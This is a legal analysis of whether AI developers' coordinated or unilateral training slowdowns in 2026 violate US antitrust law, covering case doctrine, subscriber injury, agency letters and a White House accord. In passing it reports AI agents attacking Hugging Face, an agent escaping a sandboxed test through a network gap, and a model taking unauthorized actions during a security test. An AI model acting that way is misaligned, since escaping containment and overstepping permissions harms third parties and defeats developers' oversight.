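### Did anyone slow down?

Companies violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing, whether or not they then act on the agreement, as the Supreme Court held in *Nash v. United States* (1913). In theory, therefore, the four companies could have broken the law on September 12 even if they had released new models the next day.

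In practice, plaintiffs without direct evidence of an agreement need parallel conduct from which a court can infer one. The *Buist* plaintiffs had no such conduct to describe when they sued. They concede that development takes months and that any effect on products has not yet appeared. They argue instead that the agreement has already changed each company's incentives to invest and release models, but they would need the companies' internal plans to prove it.

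Soon afterward, on September 26, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped from a closed test environment and that the company was pausing training for a second time. The escape gave OpenAI an obvious reason to pause even if Amodei had never published the essay. The plaintiffs would have a better argument if another developer stopped training in the same week without such an incident.

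### An agreement to hold back research

Even if the plaintiffs proved an agreement on pace, they would still have to persuade the court to treat slower improvement as an output restraint and condemn it per se. Their best American precedent is *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* (1969). The Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution-control equipment, and of agreeing to install new devices only on dates they set together. The carmakers accepted a consent decree, so no court decided whether they had broken the law.

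The case shows that the government has long treated an agreement to delay a technology as an antitrust matter. It is less useful as authority for the per se rule, because the carmakers settled and because they allegedly delayed equipment that made their product safer, whereas the AI companies would say that they were delaying their product until it was safer.

If the court chose the rule of reason, the plaintiffs would have to define a market and show that the agreement harmed competition in it. Developers outside the alleged pact, such as Meta, would then matter, because if their models were good enough to attract dissatisfied subscribers, the four companies might not be able to slow the whole market. The plaintiffs could reply that they sued these four because those companies train the most capable models, and that a subscriber who wants such a model has few other places to go.

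### What the Noerr-Pennington doctrine covers

The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases, protects competitors who jointly petition the government. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers. The Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply, even though the railroads wanted to weaken a competitor and had used misleading publicity. The Court reasoned that officials need to hear what people want and that the Constitution protects the right to petition. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Court extended the protection to a coal miners' union and large coal companies that had lobbied federal officials together.

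The doctrine protects competitors who ask the government to impose a restraint, which is the government's own act if it agrees, but not competitors who impose the restraint themselves. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants refused new cases until the city raised their pay. They argued that the boycott was a form of petition. The Supreme Court held that it was illegal per se because the lawyers had used the restraint of trade itself to pressure the city.

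The AI developers would be in the lawyers' position if they jointly stopped training models to persuade Congress to act, and in the railroads' position if they kept training while campaigning for a mandatory slowdown.

The Court drew another limit in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head* (1988). A private association published a model electrical code that many states and cities routinely adopted as law. Makers of steel tubing for electrical wires recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic tubing, which lost 394 to 390. The steel companies argued that influencing the code was a way of influencing governments. The Court refused to protect them because the association was a private body whose members had their own economic interests.

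Applied to the events of 2026, the doctrine probably works out as follows:

| Statement or conduct | Protected? |
|---|---|
| The July petition to the US government | Yes |
| Amodei's request for a waiver | Yes |
| Hassabis's proposal for a federally supervised standards body | Yes, as a proposal to the government |
| The leaders' public posts of September 12 | Partly, if they supported government action and did not promise private action |
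| Meetings to prepare a joint request to the government | Usually |
| Meetings to set a common pace | No |
| A private standards body that limits releases | No |
| A joint slowdown before any law requires one | No |

The posts are difficult because Amodei put a request to the government and a proposal to rivals in the same essay. The companies could compare the exchange to the railroads' publicity campaign, which addressed the public to influence legislators. The plaintiffs would answer that Altman said OpenAI would not wait for legislation. An executive who wants this protection would be safer replying "we will support a law" than "I agree".

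The Court wrote in *Pennington* that a judge may still admit evidence of protected lobbying to show the purpose and character of other conduct, as long as it is not unduly prejudicial. The plaintiffs can therefore accept that the companies were free to ask for a waiver and still cite the request. But a judge may hesitate to let them rely heavily on it, because companies that are unsure whether a plan is legal would be less willing to ask the government if plaintiffs could use the question against them.

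The companies' requests for legal protection have had little success. Trump rejected the calls for regulation, according to Huamani, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption for the companies. The law protects a petition even if it fails, but the companies would need an exemption to protect a slowdown.

### How would subscribers suffer?

A private plaintiff must also show antitrust injury, meaning harm that results from a loss of competition. The Supreme Court set this requirement in *Brunswick Corporation v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). Brunswick, which made bowling equipment, had taken over bowling alleys that could not pay their debts. Rival alleys complained that their profits would have been higher if the failing ones had closed. The Court rejected the claim because the rivals were objecting to increased competition.

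The subscribers allege the right kind of harm, since antitrust law is meant to protect customers who get a worse product because sellers stopped competing. They also buy directly from the companies they are suing, whereas the electricity buyers in the coal case were several steps removed from the coal market. It is harder for the subscribers to show that the harm has happened and how large it is.

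They call it a "quality-adjusted overcharge". A subscriber pays partly for the improvements that the company keeps releasing, so if those improvements come more slowly, the subscriber gets less for the money even though the price has not risen.

A hypothetical example shows how they might calculate it. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month. By next March, competition would have given subscribers a model worth $30 a month to them, but because of an agreement, the one they have is worth only $26. Each subscriber loses $4 a month, which comes to $40 million a month for ten million subscribers, or $120 million after tripling.

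The result depends heavily on what the company would have charged for the better model. If it had raised the price to $24, a subscriber would have gained $6 a month, the difference between $30 and $24. The subscriber gains the same amount from the weaker model at $20, so there would be no loss. There would also be no loss if the company would have offered the better model only in a more expensive plan. The plaintiffs would need evidence about future prices and plans for models that do not yet exist.

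The plaintiffs sued six days after the alleged agreement, which makes their damages claim even harder to prove. Only about a fifth of monthly subscribers would have paid a bill in that time, and they would have used models that the companies had finished before September 12, so none of them could yet have received a worse product because of the agreement. Some subscribers might have bought annual plans expecting faster progress, but the agreement could not have affected the price of any plan bought before September 12.

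The Ninth Circuit has been wary of claims about what competition might have produced. In *City of Oakland v. Oakland Raiders* (2021), the city argued that the National Football League had kept the number of teams artificially low, and that Oakland would otherwise have kept a team or found a new one. The court thought the claim too speculative, because nobody could know how many teams there would have been or where they would have played. The subscribers would have to make similar guesses about unreleased models, though unlike Oakland they bought the product.

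ChatGPT subscribers brought a partly comparable suit in the *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation complaint* (2025), which challenged an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed* (Miller, 2026) reports that the subscribers claimed the agreement was secret and had inflated prices, and that Microsoft called their injury indirect and speculative. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that the judge dismissed the antitrust claim. The *Buist* plaintiffs have a more direct connection to the defendants, because the ChatGPT subscribers had bought nothing from Microsoft in that transaction.

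Microsoft had also argued that the subscribers were trying to avoid an arbitration clause in OpenAI's user terms, as Riley (2025) reported in *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*. The judge refused to send that case to arbitration. OpenAI may have a better chance in *Buist*, since the terms are its own. If it succeeded, ChatGPT subscribers might have to pursue their claims individually in arbitration. People who subscribe only to another company's chatbot could still sue OpenAI, because each member of a conspiracy is liable for all the damage the conspiracy causes.

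#### The request for an injunction

Damages compensate for past harm, but Section 16 of the Clayton Act lets a plaintiff seek an injunction against "threatened loss or damage". In *Zenith Radio Corporation v. Hazeltine Research* (1969), the Supreme Court required only "a significant threat of injury" from a violation that is about to happen or likely to continue. The Court added in *Cargill v. Monfort of Colorado* (1986) that the threatened harm must come from a loss of competition.

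The subscribers fit this rule much better. They do not have to quantify the harm in dollars or show that a model has already been delayed. If they can plausibly allege a continuing agreement to slow development, worse models next year are a fairly natural result.

The plaintiffs would still have to show that an injunction would help. A judge could forbid the companies from coordinating their pace, but could not sensibly order them to develop AI faster. If all four were slowing down for their own reasons, they could obey the order and continue to do so. The order would also have to leave them free to discuss the dangers of AI in public, for the First Amendment reasons that Judge Batten raised in the bag fee case.

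### What would probably decide a motion to dismiss

Any forecast is tentative, because no judge has ruled on these arguments and the plaintiffs wrote their complaint within a week of the events. The injury arguments threaten the damages claim most. The request for an injunction would probably depend on whether the facts plausibly suggest that the companies made commitments to one another about the pace of AI development. *Noerr-Pennington* is unlikely to end the case, because the plaintiffs do not challenge the lobbying itself.

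The subscribers would probably lose if their only evidence were the essay and the posts. The executives posted within hours of the proposal, but they were replying to an essay that the whole industry was discussing, so the timing does not suggest a secret arrangement. None of them accepted a limit on development. The passengers in the bag fee case survived a motion to dismiss because they could point to a specific fee that Delta then introduced and AirTran matched, but the subscribers have no comparable act to point to.

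The working group makes dismissal less certain. A judge might conclude that regular private meetings among rivals, combined with public support for slower progress, justify at least limited discovery. Questioning one or two executives, as the trial judge allowed in *Kendall*, could settle fairly cheaply what the group discussed. But a judge who applies *Kendall* strictly would want the plaintiffs to say what the rivals agreed to at the meetings, and so far they can say only that the meetings happened.

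On these facts, the court will most likely dismiss the complaint but let the plaintiffs amend it, with SpaceXAI the defendant least likely to return to the case. An amended complaint could be considerably stronger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were later reported to be planning a standards body without government oversight, and *Allied Tube* suggests that its rules would have no special protection from antitrust liability. If those rules required members to hold back models for a fixed time, the plaintiffs could point to a term that a company could break, which they now lack.

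## Slowing down alone and saying so

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work and told the public why. Neither company said it would speed up again if its rivals did not follow, so these slowdowns carry much less antitrust risk than Anthropic's conditional pledge in June. A plaintiff could still question whether each company had its own reason to slow down, and some of the reasons are easier to check than others.

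### Pauses after escapes

OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. It shut them down and stopped running its most capable models on research tasks in which they could execute code or reach the internet. In late July it also began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, for the latest models it intended to release. It announced the pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

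The reasons OpenAI gave were the attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have hacking ability that the company classes as "Critical" in its Preparedness Framework. It wanted to meet its own standards for monitoring and security before continuing. It did not ask rivals to pause or say that it was waiting for them.

The new safeguards were expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work. A company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and lost customers, which is an obvious explanation for spending that could otherwise look like action against self-interest. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* pointed out that the pause was narrower than the word implies. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, so subscribers would struggle to show that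 the pause had cost them much.

Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it too had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The company cited two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

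To an outsider, the pauses look like parallel conduct. Two rivals stopped some of their training in the same summer, after executives at both had signed the July petition on pacing. A commentator known as Roon, whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether the pauses were a "Pacing the frontier success story". The subscribers suing the developers also allege that a working group of the companies began meeting in July.

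But each company had its own incident to deal with, and OpenAI announced its two-week pause only after it had ended, so Anthropic could not have used the announcement to time a matching pause. Both pauses also came before the exchange of September 12, so they could not have resulted from an agreement made that day. The pauses would help the subscribers only if the companies had reached an understanding in July.

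OpenAI's second pause has the clearest reason. On September 20, an agent was training on a search task with access only to a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the company's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) that OpenAI would resume only after it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and tested the system further with simulated attacks. Kahn observed in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) that the improvements OpenAI had announced in August had evidently not been enough.

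The conditions for resuming show that this pause did not depend on rivals. The gap would have been just as dangerous, and OpenAI would have had to close it, whether or not Google had kept training through October.

Siddiqui (2026) reported on September 11, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that Altman had also told employees OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement might be hard to reach. Telling employees about the idea is not the same as proposing it to a competitor. However, the subscribers could cite the remark to argue that OpenAI wanted more than it could achieve alone, and could ask in discovery whether Altman had raised the idea with Anthropic or Google.

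Siddiqui also reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription because it was short of computing power. That limited output for a reason unrelated to safety or rivals, so a plaintiff who counted every restriction from that month as part of a slowdown would wrongly include it.

Some safety advocates wanted the companies to go further. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Ad hoc decisions carry less antitrust risk, however, because a rival can plan around a pause it can predict and verify more easily than one that begins with an accident and ends with a repair.

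### "Voluntary and unilateral"

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described the "voluntary and unilateral actions" that Anthropic had already taken. Most importantly, Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

The delay gave the company time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and to protect it from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's statement that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its own progress by January. Amodei did not mention any rival's schedule as a condition.

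According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. The delay is meant to slow the process by which AI improves itself. Amodei wants a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is thus adopting a short delay alone and asking the government to require a longer one of everyone, so that the law, rather than private companies, would impose the larger restraint.

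This delay is harder to explain than OpenAI's pauses because there was no accident. A plaintiff could ask why Anthropic needed a higher standard in November, two months after Amodei had called on the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic's best answer would be the work it did during the delay. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Internal records of who proposed the delay and why would be even better evidence, as Delta's documents were in the bag fee case.

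One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, or whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and was spending the six weeks on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. That would embarrass the company but help it in an antitrust case, because a company that works at its usual pace has not restrained anything.

Amodei also hopes that other companies will follow. In the essay he described a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that a safety practice is possible and market pressure pushes others to adopt it. For example, he asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He wrote that those companies often become more interested in the practice because they want to hire the same people.

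This is competition on safety, which antitrust law permits. A rival that admits outside evaluators to attract engineers is acting for its own reasons. The argument is less convincing for a delay. Anthropic gains little commercially if rivals copy its security, but if they copy its delay, it no longer loses ground to them. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

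Stone Container also cut its own output at a cost and hoped rivals would respond, but the FTC found no good business reason for the cut. Anthropic has stated one for its slowdown. Its announcement was also relevant to people other than rivals, since the company had gone public on November 19 and its new shareholders would want to know that the next model would be late.

The share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A plaintiff might say investors expected less competition, and Anthropic might say they valued safety. One day's trading in a stock less than two weeks old would be weak evidence for either explanation.

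### Five ways to announce a pause

The wording of an announcement can matter as much as the decision behind it. Suppose Anthropic is choosing among five true announcements. None would violate Section 1 by itself, so the table shows the Section 1 risk if rivals then pause too. It also shows the Section 5 risk, which exists even if nobody responds. The announcements are listed from least to most risky.

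| Announcement | Section 1, if rivals then pause | Section 5, without any response |
|---|---|---|
| "We will pause if a law requires everyone to." | Very low | Very low |
| "We are pausing because our model failed a test." | Low | Very low |
| The same, with a notice that others may wish to know | Low to moderate | Low |
| "We will pause if our rivals do." | Moderate to high | Moderate |
| "We will pause for six months from March if OpenAI and Google confirm by February." | Very high | High |

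A company that promises to pause if a law requires it promises only what it would have to do anyway. The government would impose the pause, and nobody would pause unless Congress passed the law. The promise may also help legislators judge how companies would react to the law, so the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine would probably protect it as part of a campaign for the law.

The antitrust risk rises slightly when a company pauses after a failed test, because it actually stops work and has no legal duty to do so. If two rivals stop in the same month, a plaintiff can allege parallel conduct. But the test gives the company a reason to stop even if every rival keeps going, which should protect it under Section 5 as well. The protection disappears if the test is a pretext.

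**A notice to others.** The notice adds a message meant for competitors, and how much that matters depends on its content. Suppose the model escaped through a gap in a network filter that many companies use. If Anthropic describes the gap, a rival can check its own filter, find the same problem and stop for its own reasons. If Anthropic also says it will not resume until March, rivals learn how long they can wait without falling behind, which they do not need to know to repair a filter.

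**A promise that depends on rivals.** The legal risk rises most when the company goes from the notice to saying "we will pause if our rivals do". It no longer gives a reason for stopping that applies to it alone, and it tells competitors how to bring the pause about. If OpenAI and Google then stop without a failed test of their own, a court could compare them to the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit*, who joined a plan by taking part in it. The statement is also somewhat riskier than Anthropic's June pledge, because rivals could accept it immediately, while they could not have triggered the pledge until someone had built verification systems. It is weaker as a Section 5 case because it does not specify how long anyone would stop.

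The last announcement names the parties and gives the pause's length, its starting date and a deadline for accepting, all of which the June pledge lacked. It might show legislators that Anthropic was serious, but only OpenAI and Google could use the deadline. The FTC could treat the announcement as an invitation to collude even if both companies ignored it, and the First Amendment would be a weak defense.

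If Google and OpenAI both confirmed, a plaintiff would have direct evidence of an agreement to limit development, and Anthropic would have to argue that the per se rule does not apply to research. If Google confirmed but OpenAI said nothing, the condition would fail and nobody would have to pause in March. But Anthropic and Google would arguably have already agreed on what they would do if OpenAI joined, and companies can violate Section 1 by making an agreement they never carry out.

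OpenAI's September announcement is almost exactly like the one about a failed test. Amodei's November essay is harder to classify. His proposed waiting period for all developers is most like the promise to obey a law. The six-week delay is closest to the notice, since Anthropic gave its own reason but also published dates and hoped other developers would do the same. The delay would become more like the conditional promise if Anthropic decided in January to extend it because rivals had delayed their own models.

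### A waiver, guidance or a statute

Companies that want to slow down together need some change in the law, or at least more certainty about it. In September Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing, which suggests that its lawyers had antitrust law in mind. Later that month Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, and Senator Josh Hawley oppose a waiver.

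Amodei has not asked for protection from other kinds of liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a passage in which he wrote that companies should remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. This makes the waiver look less like a general plea for immunity, but it doesn't settle how broad the waiver should be. If it covered only conversations, the companies could lawfully discuss a limit on development but would still break the law by adopting one together.

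Felstead also rejects a general exemption. He wants the Justice Department and the FTC to explain when a court should judge a pausing arrangement under the rule of reason instead of condemning it per se. His first choice is a statute requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring, but he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. Amodei's November proposal is similar to that statute. He wants the law to block models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

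Hanley and Rao want no exemption. They proposed a way to structure talks on AI safety "until real leadership arrives in Washington".

Antitrust experts seem to agree with much of this. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of them in November how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires slowing down. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another preferred regulating AI in advance, because the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to keep it safe on their own.

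One expert who wanted guidance disliked the argument that the agencies could approve a slowdown because its safety benefits outweighed the lost competition. *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids that tradeoff, and if the agencies accepted it, other industries could ask for the same treatment in the name of other social goals. Guidance therefore works best for cooperation that restrains competition only slightly, such as sharing test methods. The agencies would have trouble approving a joint pause without changing the rule they were supposed to explain.

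The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department have begun to reconsider their approach to collaborations between competitors. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on the subject, leaving companies without a general statement of the government's approach. By late June 2026 they had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents wanted protection for AI developers that work together on safety, according to Felstead. In mid-November the Chamber's experts were still calling for guidance on the question.

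### What a letter from the agencies can do

Companies can seek guidance on a plan without waiting for new guidelines. They can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Both procedures are for proposed conduct, so the developers could use them for the standards body that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are reportedly planning, but not to obtain approval for meetings they have already held.

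Suppose the three companies propose that the body collect reports of how models escape from test environments and circulate them to members, leaving out release dates and training schedules. In 2000 the Justice Department told the Electric Power Research Institute, a research group for the power industry, that it did not intend to challenge a similar exchange of information about cybersecurity. The participants had ruled out discussions of prices, purchasing and future product innovation. AI developers could copy most of that plan, but a promise not to discuss future innovation would prevent them from discussing the pace of development.

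A favorable letter states only the department's present intention, so the department may still sue later, for example if the arrangement turns out to harm competition. The department says it has never brought criminal charges over conduct it had cleared after full disclosure. The FTC's commissioners can withdraw an advisory opinion, but they promise not to pursue a company that relied on it in good faith, disclosed everything and stopped promptly when told to. A staff opinion does not bind the commissioners in this way.

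Neither kind of letter binds anyone else:

| | Federal agencies | State attorneys general | Customers seeking damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Strong but revocable protection from the Justice Department | None | None |
| FTC advisory opinion | Strong but revocable protection from the FTC, if the commissioners issue it | None | None |
| Exemption passed by Congress | Yes, within its terms | Depends on whether it overrides state law | Yes, for federal claims within its terms |
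| Statute that requires a pause | Yes, for what it requires | Yes, for what it requires | Yes, for what it requires |

A letter would not have stopped the subscribers from suing, though the companies could have shown it to the judge. To get one, the companies would have had to write down what they planned to exchange and what they would keep to themselves. That record might have made it harder for a later plaintiff to suggest that the meetings had a hidden subject, but it could also have hurt the companies if their conduct went beyond what they had described.

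US law already has at least one narrow waiver of the sort Amodei wants. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defense to antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary, government-sponsored agreement to meet a national defense need. The government supervises the process, and the Attorney General must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the purpose. Congress might demand similar conditions for an AI waiver. Such an agreement differs sharply from a standards body that operates without government oversight.

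### The White House accord

On September 29, eleven days after the subscribers sued, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei wrote that the accord called for industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised. On December 3 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

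The president cannot exempt companies from the Sherman Act by signing an accord with them, just as federal officials could not in *Socony-Vacuum*. *Noerr-Pennington* probably protects the companies' negotiations with the White House, but not everything they do afterward to carry out voluntary commitments. The current administration is unlikely to sue them for doing what it asked, but state attorneys general and customers could, and private plaintiffs generally have four years to seek damages.

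The accord matters more as evidence. If all six companies hire auditors in the last week of December, the deadline the government gave them would explain the timing without a conspiracy. Their position would be much like that of the carmakers that each accepted California's terms on emissions. A company can also cite the accord as its own reason for admitting evaluators, whatever its rivals do.

That explanation covers only what the companies promised the government. If three of them also postponed training runs until February, a deadline for hiring auditors would not explain the delay. An auditor shared by several developers could also create a new risk by telling each of them when the others planned to train. Each company could reduce that risk by forbidding its auditor to disclose its schedule to the others.

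The companies signed the accord more than two weeks after the statements of September 12, so it cannot explain them. The accord could make an injunction harder to draft, because a judge would have to bar the companies from coordinating their pace while allowing the audits they had promised the president.
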